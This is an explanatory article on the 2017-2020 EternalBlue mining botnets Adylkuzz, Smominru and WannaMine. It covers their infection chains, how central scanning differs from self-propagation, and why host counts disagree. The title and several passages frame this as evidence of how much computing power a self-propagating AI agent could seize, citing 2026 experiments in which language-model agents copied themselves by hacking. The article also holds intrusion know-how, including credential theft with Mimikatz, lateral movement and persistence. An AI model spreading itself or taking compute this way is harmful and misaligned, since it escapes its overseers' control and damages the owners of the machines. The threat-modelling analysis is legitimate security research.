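# Large mining botnets built on EternalBlue: Adylkuzz, Smominru and WannaMine, and what they suggest about compute held by a self-propagating AI agent

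## What is a mining botnet, and what made 2017 different?

A mining botnet is a large group of computers that criminals have taken over, usually without the owners noticing, and use to earn cryptocurrency. Starting in the spring of 2017, three of them, which security companies named Adylkuzz, Smominru and WannaMine, spread with the help of EternalBlue, a hacking tool that had leaked from an American intelligence agency. Defenders counted more than 526,000 infected machines in one of the three. Outsiders could estimate how much computing power the operators had taken and how long they kept it. That record became relevant again in 2026, when researchers had AI agents built on language models copy themselves onto other computers by hacking them.

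Each of these computers, whether an office PC or a server in a data centre, is called a host. Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on. Broadly, it gets onto a host either because someone lets it in, for instance by opening an attachment, or through a flaw in software already running on the host. Code that uses such a flaw is called an exploit. The software maker's fix is called a patch, and it protects only the hosts where someone has installed it.

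Once on the host, the malware typically contacts a command server, which the operator uses to send instructions and files. All the hosts that one operator controls make up a botnet. The operator can use them to send spam, flood a website with traffic or mine cryptocurrency, and can switch them from one job to another.

A worm is malware whose copies find and infect further hosts without a person directing each step. The term describes how malware spreads, while "botnet" describes who controls the infected machines, so a campaign can be one without the other. Adylkuzz was a botnet but not strictly a worm. According to SonicWall's *Attackers use EternalBlue exploit to enroll Adylkuzz mining botnet*, the malware could not spread on its own, and the attackers used separate tools to scan for targets and break in.

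### How a hijacked processor earns money

A cryptocurrency records payments in a public ledger, the blockchain, which grows by one block of transactions at a time. Computers called miners compete to add the next block. With no known shortcut, each miner repeatedly runs the block's data through a scrambling function, called a hash, making small changes until a result meets a set condition. The first miner to succeed receives newly issued coins. The number of attempts per second is the hash rate, and a miner's chance of winning the next block equals its share of the network's total hash rate.

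A single PC's share is so small that it could take years to win a block, so miners join a mining pool. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) explains that a pool divides the puzzle among its members and, when it wins a block, splits the reward in proportion to the hash rate each member contributed. To collect, a member gives the pool an identifier, usually a payment address, which works much like an account number. A criminal who already controls the hosts needs little else, because they can install a legitimate, free mining program and enter their own address in its settings.

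In May 2017 a block of the cryptocurrency Monero paid 7.58 XMR (the currency's unit), or about $205. The network produced a block roughly every two minutes, or 720 a day, so all the world's miners together earned about 5,460 XMR a day. A botnet with one percent of the network's hash rate could expect about 55 XMR of that, worth nearly $1,500 at the time. You can also work out a botnet's hash rate from its daily income, then estimate how many hosts were actually mining by guessing the speed of a typical host.

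Monero's ledger hides who paid whom and how much, but many mining pools publish the current hash rate and the total paid for any address that mines with them. For their study, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil extracted payment addresses from malware and looked them up at the pools. This method is limited because some pools publish nothing and operators change addresses. Some operators also put a proxy, a relay that gathers the work of many hosts, between the botnet and the pool, so the pool has contact with only one machine. Sums from pool records are therefore best read as minimums.

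Honest miners profit only if the reward exceeds the cost of hardware and electricity. Criminals pass both costs to the victim, as Secureworks' *Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Landscape* points out, so a host too slow to be profitable for its owner can still be worth hijacking. Each host earns money very slowly, though, so the operator needs many hosts and has to keep them for a long time.

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, had become unsuitable for mining botnets some years earlier, because manufacturers had built chips that only compute Bitcoin's hash, and an ordinary processor earns almost nothing in competition with them. Monero, launched in 2014, uses a puzzle that needs memory as well as calculation, which removed much of the advantage of special chips. Its developers also changed the algorithm from time to time so that a chip designed for one version would be useless for the next. Ordinary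 PCs and servers could compete again, but only to a degree. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, a report by the security company that tracked two of the three botnets, says that desktop computers could no longer mine even Monero effectively, but that a botnet of them could still be lucrative. Botnet operators could profit from such inefficient machines because they did not pay for the electricity.

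Mining botnets existed years before 2017. Secureworks analysed one that installed Bitcoin miners in August 2011, and a study that UC San Diego summarised followed Bitcoin-mining malware from December 2011 to November 2013 and found infected PCs in more than 60 countries. Mining malware later shifted towards Monero. Among the malware samples that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could date, the number that mined Monero rose from 281 in 2014 to about 1,600 in 2015, 8,700 in 2016 and 31,000 in 2017. (A sample is a distinct file that may have infected one host or a hundred thousand, so these figures track criminals' interest better than their success.) Samples that mined Bitcoin also became more common in 2017, but the mining pools the two researchers could query had paid the malware's Bitcoin addresses less than $5,000 in total. They concluded that malware had mined at least 4.37 percent of all Monero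 in circulation by 2019.

Monero's rising price helped too. Trend Micro, another security company, put it at $13 in January 2017 and $325 in February 2018, and the company's detections of mining malware peaked in between, at 116,361 in October 2017. But most of the price rise came after the first of the three botnets had started. The May block reward implies a price of about $27, double the January price but less than a tenth of the price in February 2018. The rise gave criminals a good reason to continue, but it explains less well why mining on this scale took off in the last days of April. Explaining that timing requires looking at how the miners got into computers.

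### EternalBlue and DoublePulsar

Windows computers share files and printers over a network through a protocol called SMB. Windows mishandled certain messages sent using the first version, SMBv1. The US National Security Agency found the flaw, wrote EternalBlue to exploit it, and kept it secret for more than five years. An attacker with EternalBlue sends specially built messages to a vulnerable computer, which make it run the attacker's code.

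An attacker can use EternalBlue without a password or any action by the host's user. Avast's *Meet Adylkuzz* calls the miner's advance more insidious than an email campaign for that reason. Malware that depends on email spreads only as fast as people make mistakes, while malware that uses EternalBlue is limited by the number of unpatched hosts within reach, which it can search for continuously. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft Windows SMB Server* warns that a successful attack may completely compromise the system.

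The main restriction is that the attacker must be able to reach the host's SMB service, so the host must either expose it to the open internet or be on the same internal network as a machine the attacker already controls.

EternalBlue only gives an attacker access to a machine. Attackers often used it to install DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same leak. A backdoor is a hidden program that lets an outsider send a host more code to run. DoublePulsar works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code has the widest powers over the machine. CCIRC's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Miner Distribution Campaign* (2017), an alert from the Canadian government's cyber incident centre, noted that the backdoor could install other malware just as well as a miner. The operators chose to mine, and nothing about their method of entry required it. Any use of these botnets as evidence about other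 kinds of software depends on that point.

The history of Adylkuzz is close to a natural experiment on what the leak added. McAfee (2017) had samples of the miner from as early as October 2014 and found that its code had changed little since then. But its use began to rise in April 2017. The currency was also much the same as before, so the new element was the means of delivery.

### The order of events

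Microsoft released its patch on 14 March 2017, according to its support page, *MS17-010* (2017). On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, DoublePulsar and other NSA tools for free. Within about a week, researchers were reporting DoublePulsar on tens of thousands of computers, and by 25 April some estimates had reached several hundred thousand.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Time since the patch |
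|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | – |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue and DoublePulsar | 31 days |
| 24 April or 2 May | Adylkuzz begins to spread | 41 or 49 days |
| 12 May | WannaCry breaks out | 59 days |
| End of May | Proofpoint begins to monitor Smominru | about 11 weeks |
| October | Panda Security reports WannaMine | about 7 months |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Adylkuzz has two because the evidence for the earlier one is indirect. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* shows payments to one of the botnet's addresses increasing on 24 April, but its researchers were not sure that their sample from that day had arrived through EternalBlue. They were confident that Adylkuzz was spreading that way by 2 May. Both dates are before WannaCry, and SecurityWeek calls Adylkuzz the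 first mining botnet to use the exploit.

Proofpoint began monitoring Smominru at the end of May, but the operators had been using one of the payment addresses on Proofpoint's list since before May. The operation was therefore older, though nobody outside it knows by how much. For WannaMine, too, the known date is that of its discovery, which Panda Security's *WannaMine* (2018) places in October 2017. Panda Security could not establish in its original report how the worm had first entered the networks where it was found.

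WannaCry, the attack most people remember from that spring, used the same exploit and backdoor for a different purpose. It was a worm that carried ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files and demands money for the key, in this case $300 to $600. It reached more than 300,000 computers in some 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, which denied it. The outbreak began on the morning of 12 May and lost most of its force the same day, when the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web domain that the worm checked before doing anything else. Once the domain answered, new copies neither encrypted files nor spread. By mid-June victims had made only 327 payments, worth about $130,000 in total.

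The miners were much harder to notice than ransomware, which displays a ransom note. Proofpoint found Adylkuzz by accident, after its researchers connected a vulnerable lab machine to the internet hoping to catch WannaCry. Several large organisations had blamed WannaCry for network problems that Proofpoint thought Adylkuzz had more likely caused. By then, Avast had blocked more than 92,000 attempts to install Adylkuzz on its customers' machines, compared with over 250,000 for WannaCry. Proofpoint suspected that Adylkuzz had somewhat limited WannaCry's spread, because it blocked SMB on the machines it infected and so prevented other malware from infecting them the same way.

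Secureworks explains that a ransomware victim pays at most once and that the attack's visibility attracts the police, whereas a miner earns money for as long as it runs. The operator therefore has a reason to keep the host working and its owner unsuspecting. Some miners run only when the processor is idle, or slow down when the user opens a program that displays processor load. But TechTarget's *Cryptojacking malware using EternalBlue to build botnets* quotes the security company CrowdStrike on a client that lost the use of nearly its whole computing environment because miners had overloaded the processors.

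All of these campaigns came after Microsoft released its patch in March. Owners had about six weeks to install it before Adylkuzz began to spread, and seven months before Panda's report on WannaMine. The March patch covered only the versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported, and a free patch for older systems such as Windows XP followed on 13 May, the day after WannaCry struck. That delay explains few of the infections, at least in WannaCry's case, because Kaspersky Lab found that about 98 percent of the affected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft did support. Late in 2018, millions of systems were still vulnerable to EternalBlue.

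The operators used a published exploit and a free mining program on hosts whose owners had not installed a free patch. Any other software able to use a known exploit would have found the same hosts available. How much computing can self-spreading software take in this way, and how long can it keep it?

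## How did Adylkuzz, Smominru and WannaMine get onto machines?

All three campaigns used EternalBlue, but they launched it from different places. Adylkuzz's operators used rented servers to attack hosts across the open internet. WannaMine used hosts it had already infected to attack others on the same internal network. Smominru's operators were attacking from a small group of servers in early 2018, and by 2019 their infected hosts were attacking too. The source of an attack determines which hosts it can reach and affects what defenders can do about it.

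### Adylkuzz

Adylkuzz attacks came from virtual private servers, which are slices of data-centre machines that anyone can rent. Proofpoint found several of these servers scanning the internet for computers that answered on SMB. When a server found one that lacked the March patch, it broke in with EternalBlue and installed DoublePulsar. The backdoor then downloaded Adylkuzz from a different machine and ran it.

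Adylkuzz first stopped any older copy of itself and blocked SMB on the host, which kept rival malware out. It then looked up the host's public IP address and downloaded the mining program, its instructions and some clean-up tools. From then on the host mined Monero for the operators.

Cybereason, another security company, saw the same sequence on the networks of several customers in Japan. A connection came in from an unfamiliar address, and as soon as it ended, a legitimate Windows service that the attackers had hijacked began to download Adylkuzz. The malware then ran as its own service with the operating system's privileges, so it could change the firewall and install other software.

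The lab machine that Proofpoint had put online to catch WannaCry joined the Adylkuzz botnet within 20 minutes. The researchers repeated the exercise several times and got the same result.

You can use that figure to estimate how fast the operators were scanning. Proofpoint identified more than 20 hosts set up to scan and attack. The internet's older and still standard addressing scheme has about 4.3 billion addresses, so 20 servers would each have to try about 180,000 a second to cover them all every 20 minutes. Free scanning programs could already do that over a fast connection. The operators may also have skipped address ranges where they expected few Windows machines, which would have made the job much easier. Proofpoint ran its test from one lab, so the 20 minutes are only a rough guide to what happened elsewhere, but the owner of an exposed, unpatched machine probably had very little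 time to protect it.

Besides the attacking hosts, Proofpoint knew of more than a dozen active command servers and expected to find many more. Most of the suspected attack addresses it published began with the same two numbers, so the operators probably rented most of their servers from a single hosting company. The operation was fairly compact, and outsiders could interfere with it. Proofpoint thanked the hosting provider Choopa and the network company Cloudflare for acting immediately when it notified them.

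SonicWall found that Adylkuzz could not spread on its own, so infected hosts did not scan for new targets. Suppose a company had one server exposed to the internet and 500 office PCs behind a firewall. Adylkuzz could infect the server, but the rented machines outside could not reach the PCs, and the infected server would not attack them. Other criminals used the same design. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, described a ransomware program called Uiwix that also arrived through EternalBlue and did not spread from the machines it infected.

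### Smominru

In early 2018 Smominru appeared to spread in a similar way. Proofpoint counted at least 25 hosts attacking with EternalBlue, all apparently in one autonomous system, a part of the internet managed by a single organisation. Other researchers had reported that Smominru's operators also attacked Microsoft SQL Server, a widely used database program, and Proofpoint thought they probably used EsteemAudit, an exploit for Windows' remote-desktop service, as well.

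The database attacks relied on weak passwords and needed no software flaw. A database server accepts logins over the network, and an attacker who logs in as its administrator can often make the machine run other programs. The attackers' software tries common usernames and passwords until one works. Ullrich (2017) warned in *If there are some unexploited MSSQL Servers With Weak Passwords Left*, a note published on 26 April, that a new SQL Server with a very simple password would last only minutes. He had received several reports that day of a sudden increase in scans for such servers, though he saw nothing new in the attacks and did not link them to any group.

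Smominru probably spread by guessing passwords before it used EternalBlue. Proofpoint's list of earlier descriptions of the malware includes Securelist's *New(ish) Mirai Spreader Poses New Risks*, which describes a Windows botnet that was distributing Mirai by January 2017, three months before EternalBlue leaked. Mirai is malware that mostly infects Linux devices such as cameras and uses them to flood websites with traffic. Trend Micro described what appears to be the same Windows program. On each infected machine, it got a list of addresses from its command server and tried to log in to each one. When it got in, it installed Mirai on Linux machines and copied itself to Windows machines.

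A 2017 campaign that researchers later identified as a variant of Smominru also used victims' machines to scan, launch attacks, store malware and act as command servers, according to the security company Guardicore, quoted by SecureWorld. The attackers replaced each machine after about a month to make detection harder.

The most complete account of an infection comes from Harpaz (2019), in *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet*, written after her team at Guardicore got into a server where the attackers kept data on their victims. By then Smominru was infecting about 4,700 machines a day. An infection through EternalBlue went roughly like this:

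1. The exploit made the host download and run a small script.
2. The script created a new administrator account for the attackers and downloaded three programs, along with more scripts.
3. One program was a Trojan, which let the attackers control the host remotely. Harpaz suspected that they used it mainly to download the Monero miner.
4. Another program altered the way the computer started up, which helped the malware to stay there.
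5. The third program prepared the host to attack others. It downloaded the files needed for network scanning, asked a server for the latest version of the worm, installed that as a Windows service and deleted itself.
6. The worm searched for more hosts. It attacked them with EternalBlue and guessed passwords for databases, remote desktop and Telnet, an old system for logging in to a computer from a distance.

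The whole process involved almost 20 different scripts and programs. In *MyKings*, a December 2019 report for the security company Sophos, Szappanos found that some of the miners also checked how many processors the host had and quit if there was only one. He thought the check was meant to avoid wasting effort on machines with too little computing power.

Harpaz points out that the version check in step five let the operators add, change or remove methods of spreading. They could give a host a new attack without breaking into it again.

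Szappanos found more than a dozen variants of the password-guessing program. A separate settings file listed the usernames and passwords to try for each service and what to do after a successful login, so the operators could change much of the program's behaviour by editing that file. Some older variants updated themselves by downloading an ordinary-looking picture of Taylor Swift with a new copy of the program attached to the end of the image.

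The group was less careful with EternalBlue. A version from August 2018 relied on the leaked NSA files, but in the package that Szappanos examined, someone had given the list of targets the wrong filename, so the attack tool could not find it and quit. A month later the group had switched to a different version of the exploit, adapted from public code on GitHub. The password-guessing program launched this exploit as a separate tool and scanned the local network from the infected host, one address at a time. People made each of these changes, whereas some of the worms in the 2026 experiments choose their own attacks.

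It is hard to tell which way in brought Smominru the most hosts. Szappanos describes password guessing as the main way into a network and EternalBlue as a tool for lateral movement, spreading from one infected host to others inside the same organisation. In some cases his data showed the genuine SQL Server program creating Smominru's files, as you would expect if the attackers had come in through the database. Harpaz also thought that the botnet relied heavily on weak passwords, but she found that 85 percent of the infected hosts ran Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008, for which a working EternalBlue exploit was freely available. Those hosts could have been infected either way, since a neglected old server may well have both a missing patch and a bad password. AhnLab's *MyKings 봇넷 분석 보고서*, a Korean report on the botnet, adds email to the confirmed ways in.

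Once Smominru had infected one machine in a network, it often spread to others. Harpaz counted over 4,900 infected networks in a month, many with dozens of infected machines. The largest, with 65 infected machines, belonged to an Italian healthcare provider. These machines did not all have to be visible from the internet, because an infected machine on the same network could reach them.

### WannaMine

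WannaMine concentrated on this second stage, spreading inside an organisation. It is unclear how it first got into networks in 2017, because Panda Security had installed its monitoring on only part of the affected networks. The company suggested that someone might have run a malicious file, or that the attackers had used an exploit from outside. In *WannaMine Cryptominer that uses EternalBlue still active*, Serper traced a 2018 outbreak to an SMB server that still lacked the patch more than a year after Microsoft had released it.

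According to a Secureworks analysis republished by the University of California, San Francisco, the infection began with a script that checked which type of Windows the host had and downloaded a matching version if necessary. The script stored the malware's components inside Windows Management Instrumentation, a system that administrators use to manage computers, and arranged for them to run again later. It then started the miner directly in the computer's memory and shut down programs connected to mining pools through certain common channels. It tried to infect other computers only after these steps, when the host was already earning money.

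To spread, WannaMine first used Mimikatz, a free program that extracts credentials from memory, to collect the usernames and passwords (or scrambled versions of passwords) that Windows had kept on the host. It then scanned the network and tried to log in with them to each computer it found. If a login succeeded, it had the new host download the script, and the process started again. If the login failed, or if there were no credentials to try, it used EternalBlue. CrowdStrike's *WannaMine Cryptomining* (2018) gives the same order.

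The 2018 version that Serper described also included PingCastle, a scanner that mapped the network and listed the computers vulnerable to EternalBlue. The malware changed the host's power settings so that the machine would not sleep and stop mining. Much of the code came from public projects, sometimes word for word. Like Smominru's operators, the people behind WannaMine mostly combined tools that others had written.

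WannaMine used stolen credentials to get onto machines that EternalBlue could not exploit. The March patch did not stop Windows from accepting a correct username and password. Many organisations have administrator accounts that work on hundreds of computers, and if an administrator has recently logged in to an unpatched PC, the credentials may still be in its memory. WannaMine could take them from there and log in to every computer where that account had sufficient rights, including patched ones, so a single unpatched PC could expose a network that was otherwise up to date.

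Symantec's *Beapy* describes a similar mining worm, which mostly hit companies in China in 2019. Beapy also combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, and Symantec says the stolen credentials allowed it to spread to patched machines. In Dark Reading's *New EternalBlue Family Member Takes Aim at Asian Web Servers*, Symantec analyst Alan Neville explains that with network credentials "you become a legitimate user". Such an intrusion is also harder to notice, because a login with a valid password resembles an administrator's ordinary work.

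The method needs a first host with credentials that also work on other machines. A password for an ordinary account may open only the PC it came from. Credentials from one company usually don't work at another, so this way of spreading tends to stop at the edge of an organisation. On Windows XP and other systems of that generation, the hosts WannaMine reached by logging in only mined and did not spread the malware.

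Inside a network, though, the combination could be very effective. CrowdStrike's client lost the use of nearly all its computers, which is easier to explain if the worm could also log in to patched machines. With EternalBlue alone, the worm could have spread that far only if almost every machine on the network was unpatched.

### Central scanning and self-propagation

In May 2017, CCIRC and Avast compared Adylkuzz's spread to WannaCry's. The comparison was correct about the exploit, but only WannaCry's copies attacked other computers themselves. People often call both kinds of campaign worms, which hides this difference.

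With central scanning, the number of new infections a day depends on the number and speed of the operators' servers. With self-propagation, every infected host also attacks others, so daily infections grow with the number of hosts already infected. Suppose rented servers infect 1,000 hosts a day, while a worm starts on one host and each infected host infects one more every day. After ten days the servers have infected 10,000 hosts and the worm only about 1,000. The worm overtakes them on the fourteenth day, and by the twentieth it has about a million hosts, compared with 20,000 for the servers.

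In practice the vulnerable hosts run out, which changes the comparison between central scanning and self-spreading. Proofpoint's test suggests that around 20 servers could find a newly exposed machine within 20 minutes. If so, Adylkuzz's operators were already finding exposed machines on the open internet almost as soon as they appeared, and had little to gain there from making their malware spread by itself. A central method can also be extremely fast if it uses a widely installed program to deliver the malware. The operators of LemonDuck, a later mining botnet, planted their malware in the update system of a program called Driver Life and also used EternalBlue. Antiy's *Typical Mining Family Series Analysis 4* cites an estimate that the malware infected 100,000 hosts within two hours. Antiy does not separate the effect of the updates from that of the exploit, but the updates alone would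 have given the attackers access to many computers at once.

The greater advantage of self-propagation is probably that it can reach machines behind firewalls. A server on the internet normally cannot open a connection to an office PC behind a firewall, however fast it scans, but an infected computer on the same internal network often can. WannaMine and the 2019 version of Smominru could therefore reach machines that Adylkuzz's attack servers could not.

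*SMB Worm Indexsinas* (Mordekoviz and Harpaz, 2021) describes a mining worm with one component that scanned the internal network and another that scanned the block of 256 internet addresses closest to the victim's own. That is far fewer addresses than Adylkuzz's servers seem to have covered, but every infected host scanned the block around its own address.

The two methods also leave defenders with different problems. If 25 servers do all the attacking, defenders can block their addresses and ask the hosting companies to shut them down. But shutdowns depend on the companies' cooperation, and the operators can rent new servers. Choopa and Cloudflare reacted at once to Adylkuzz, but SharkTech, the provider in front of Smominru's command servers, did not reply to Proofpoint. Even after the attack servers are shut down, hosts that are already infected can continue to mine as long as they can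 reach a mining pool.

Defenders have no short list of addresses to block when a worm spreads itself. Guardicore's sensors recorded more than 2,000 Indexsinas attacks from over 1,300 addresses, most likely those of earlier victims. That is about one and a half attacks per address, so blocking any one address achieved almost nothing. Defenders have to protect the targets instead, by installing the patch and by dividing networks so that computers can't contact each other over SMB unless they need to. Mordekoviz and Harpaz recommend allowing SMB traffic only to the servers that need it. This would have been especially useful against WannaMine, because it restricts logins with stolen credentials as well as exploits. Limiting where administrator accounts work would also restrict those logins.

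But even the self-propagating miners depended on a few central machines. Indexsinas used the same command domain for years, on a well-protected server in South Korea. Smominru's worm downloaded its updates and settings from more than 20 servers, by Harpaz's count, most of which belonged to the attackers. She considered them fairly hard to shut down, because many files were stored in several places and each one referred to two or three other servers.

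Computers infected with WannaMine could break into their neighbours without help, but the neighbours then had to download the malware from a command server. When the attackers noticed in October 2017 that Panda Security had found them, they took their servers offline. Until a server came back, newly compromised computers presumably had nothing to download. Two of the addresses that Panda Security recorded as offline that month were on Serper's list of active WannaMine servers in 2018. A worm could spread without such servers if each infected computer passed on everything the next one needed.

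## How many machines did they hold?

Only Smominru has a well-documented size, and even its published totals range from about 36,000 to more than 526,000. Some teams counted internet addresses and others counted machines, and several added up everything they logged over weeks or months. The figures best fit a botnet that held a few hundred thousand machines at once in January 2018 and roughly 40,000 to 70,000 in 2019 and 2020. Adylkuzz has only loose estimates, and nobody appears to have published a global count for WannaMine.

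### Counting hosts with a sinkhole

Malware often finds its command server by looking up the server's address under a domain name. Defenders can sometimes take over the domain, either by registering it themselves or by persuading the company that manages it to help. They then point it at their own server, called a sinkhole. Infected machines contact the sinkhole instead of the operator's server, and the sinkhole records the time, the sender's address and whatever the malware sent. The defenders exclude machines that aren't infected and count the rest.

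The number of IP addresses in a sinkhole's log can differ from the number of infected machines. An office usually connects all its machines to the internet through one or a few public addresses, so the Italian healthcare provider with 65 infected machines might appear in the log as a single host. Home connections cause the opposite error, because many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time. A PC whose address changes daily looks like 30 hosts after a month. Malware that sends a separate identifier for each host avoids both problems.

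A longer count gives a higher total, even when defenders can tell every host apart. Suppose a botnet always holds 10,000 hosts but loses and replaces 1,000 of them every day. A sinkhole that ran for one day would log about 11,000 hosts, and one that ran for 30 days would log about 40,000. Both totals would be correct, but the operator would never have had more than 10,000 machines at once. A sinkhole can also undercount, because it misses hosts that are switched off and hosts whose malware contacts some other domain.

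WannaCry shows how far apart the results can be. The domain Marcus Hutchins used to stop the worm also worked as a sinkhole. *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017), published on his blog, MalwareTech, warned that the public graph of infections was slightly too high because people had posted the domain online and the graph included visits from ordinary browsers. Without those visits, the total was 416,989 connections by the morning of 19 May, almost all from infections that the domain had stopped.

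Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) also used sinkhole data but put the number of affected systems in the millions. It estimated that the ransomware disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the sinkhole domain went live, and that the worm reached another 2 to 3 million afterwards without doing damage. It also estimated that the domain made 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections harmless, or roughly five to eight for each of those later systems. Even for one outbreak with a well-known sinkhole, a figure of 400,000, 3 million or 15 million could therefore be defensible, depending on what is counted.

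### Smominru

The largest figure for Smominru comes from a sinkhole that Proofpoint ran in January 2018 with abuse.ch and the Shadowserver Foundation, two groups that track malware. They found more than 526,000 infected Windows hosts. Proofpoint did not publish how long the sinkhole ran or how the team told hosts apart.

Proofpoint reported that the mining pool banned the botnet's payment address several days after the sinkhole operation began, and that the botnet's operators stopped using that address around 13 January. The sinkhole therefore probably started in early January and had run for about four weeks at most when Proofpoint published its results at the end of the month.

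Proofpoint believed most of the hosts were servers, which would make its count more reliable because servers tend to keep the same address. But in later counts, more than half of the infected machines ran Windows 7, a desktop system. The botnet may have changed by then, or Proofpoint's count may have included many PCs with changing addresses.

A year later, a script on the infected machines gave outsiders another way to count them. Mertens found it on the last day of 2018 and described it in *Malicious Script Leaking Data via FTP* (2019). It made each machine upload a file to the attackers' server, with the machine's public and internal addresses in the filename. Another program on the server collected the files almost immediately, but Mertens could still list most of them as they arrived, and he recorded 35,984 different addresses in two days. He did not name the botnet, but Szappanos later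 identified it as Smominru.

This count is probably too low. Mertens missed some of the files, and his two days included the New Year holiday, when many office PCs would have been off.

IBM X-Force's *Credential Dumping Campaign Hits Multinational Corporations* describes what is very likely the same operation in February 2019. IBM did not name the botnet either, but the filenames began with the same two addresses, and the files held the same kind of information. IBM counted 84,683 addresses over 11 days. If the botnet was about the same size in both months, the nine extra days added some 5,400 addresses a day. Some would have belonged to new victims, and others to old victims whose addresses had changed.

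The machines uploaded 1,663,156 files in those 11 days, about 20 for each address. IBM took this volume as a sign that each organisation had many infected devices. That may be right, but a single machine uploading a file twice a day would produce about the same number per address, so the file count alone doesn't show how many machines shared an address.

The Chinese security company Antiy (2019) published a much higher figure, a maximum of 346,525 victim hosts between April and August 2019. It also reported more than 100,000 new victims in a typical month. At that rate, a running total that still counted cleaned machines would reach 346,525 in about three months. Antiy's figure is probably such a total, although the company presented it as the size of the botnet.

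Harpaz had the most direct evidence, the operators' own records. These listed each victim's internal and public addresses, so machines that shared a connection could still appear separately. She reported that the botnet infected 90,000 machines in August 2019, at a rate of 4,700 a day.

Those two numbers don't match, because 4,700 infections a day would total nearly 146,000 in a 31-day month, while 90,000 in a month is only about 2,900 a day. The daily rate may come from a period of about 19 days. Or it may include repeat infections, since a quarter of the victims were reinfected, while the monthly total counts each machine once. Harpaz doesn't explain the difference, so it is safest to treat the rate as between 2,900 and 4,700 a day.

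Szappanos based the figure of about 45,000 hosts in his December 2019 report on roughly 43,900 public addresses. He left out another 10,973 machines for which he had only internal addresses. Thousands of unrelated networks use the same internal addresses, so he was less confident that each one represented a different computer. Including them would bring the total to almost 55,000.

The machine count depends heavily on the time period. In *Mykings jumps on the Corona train* (2020), Szappanos reported that about 40,000 machines were part of the botnet at any given time, but more than 175,000 had been part of it at some point since the start of the year.

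FreeBuf's *Mykings僵尸网络新变种已感染超5万台电脑* (2020), an article on a Chinese security site, instead inferred more than 50,000 computers from the botnet's mining speed of 1,000,000 hashes per second. That is only 20 hashes per second per computer, very slow even for an old PC. Far fewer machines could have produced the same output at full speed, so this estimate adds little support to the others.

| Period | Source | Published figure | What it measures |
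|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Proofpoint | more than 526,000 | Hosts that contacted a sinkhole |
| New Year 2019, two days | Mertens | 35,984 | Addresses of machines uploading files |
| February 2019, 11 days | IBM X-Force | 84,683 | Addresses of machines uploading files |
| April to August 2019 | Antiy | 346,525 | Victim hosts, probably a running total |
| August 2019 | Harpaz | 90,000 | Machines infected during the month |
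| Autumn 2019 | Szappanos | about 43,900 | Public addresses of infected machines |
| Early to mid-2020 | Szappanos | about 40,000 | Machines infected at a given time |
| Early to mid-2020 | Szappanos | more than 175,000 | Machines infected since 1 January |
| October 2020 | FreeBuf | more than 50,000 | Computers inferred from the hash rate |

The teams may also have been looking at different parts of the botnet. *Smominru Botnet Infected Over 500,000 Windows Machines*, a BleepingComputer article republished by the Bangladeshi government's incident team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, says most reports before Proofpoint's had covered only a fraction of the operation. The same could be true of some later ones. Mertens and IBM each watched one upload server, so their counts would miss any infected machines that did not report to it.

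Darktrace's *Botnets*, which describes Smominru infections on customers' networks between March and August 2023, still uses the 2018 figure, giving "over 520,000" as the number of infections since 2016. The true total must be considerably higher, because the botnet gained 90,000 machines in one month of 2019. The figure is also not a useful estimate of the botnet's size in 2023.

### Adylkuzz and WannaMine

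The usual claim is that Adylkuzz infected hundreds of thousands of machines. This dates from the first days after its discovery, when the trade publication SC Magazine quoted a Proofpoint researcher who wrote that "initial statistics" suggested an attack on "hundreds of thousands of PCs and servers worldwide". The current version of Proofpoint's post still suggests that the attack may have been larger than WannaCry, but no longer includes that number.

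*Another large-scale cyberattack underway* (2017), a story by the news agency AFP, also mentioned hundreds of thousands of computers. AFP had spoken to Proofpoint, so its story isn't independent support.

The following January, Proofpoint judged Smominru to be probably twice the size of Adylkuzz. Halving Smominru's sinkhole total of 526,000 gives only a rough estimate of 263,000 hosts for Adylkuzz, because Proofpoint based the comparison on hash rate, which depends on how fast the machines are and how many hours a day they mine. The sinkhole total may also include many hosts that were never in the botnet at the same time. The comparison makes it plausible that Adylkuzz had at least 100,000 hosts, but does not establish it.

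Avast's figure of more than 92,000 counts attacks that its software blocked, so none of them added a host to the botnet. The figure also doesn't show how many machines the attackers tried to infect. If they returned to every exposed machine every 20 minutes, as Proofpoint's test suggests they could, they would make 72 attempts a day on each, and about 50 machines could account for all 92,000 attempts in the 25 days that Avast had been watching. The real number of targets was surely much higher, but it can't be worked out from the number of attempts. Avast's figure also leaves out attacks on people who didn't use its software.

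Another approach is to scan the internet for DoublePulsar, the backdoor that Adylkuzz's operators installed. In April 2017, SC Magazine reported on scans by two companies. On 21 April, BinaryEdge found 106,410 machines with the backdoor, almost twice the 56,586 that Below0Day found the same day. Three days later, BinaryEdge's count had risen to 183,107.

Even a perfect scan for DoublePulsar would not have measured the size of Adylkuzz. Anyone could install the backdoor after the leak, and both companies ran their 21 April scans before Adylkuzz began to spread. Adylkuzz also blocked SMB on each host it infected, so a later scan that looked for the backdoor through SMB would have missed those hosts.

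WannaMine is even harder to measure, because Serper and CrowdStrike wrote about outbreaks at individual companies and neither gave a worldwide total. TechCrunch reported in September 2018 that WannaMine had infected more than 1,000 machines in a day at one company. That shows how quickly it could spread through a large network, but it doesn't help estimate how many networks it had entered.

The same article mentioned at least 919,000 servers still vulnerable to EternalBlue, according to the search engine Shodan. Those were potential victims of any malware that used the exploit. The figure excluded vulnerable machines behind firewalls.

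WannaMine's design may help explain why no one counted it. Serper's list gives its servers as IP addresses, which defenders can't redirect as they can a domain. They would need the hosting company's help, and the companies Serper contacted had not replied when he published. A sinkhole would also have undercounted WannaMine badly, because it spread mostly among machines that shared an internet connection.

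### Where the machines were

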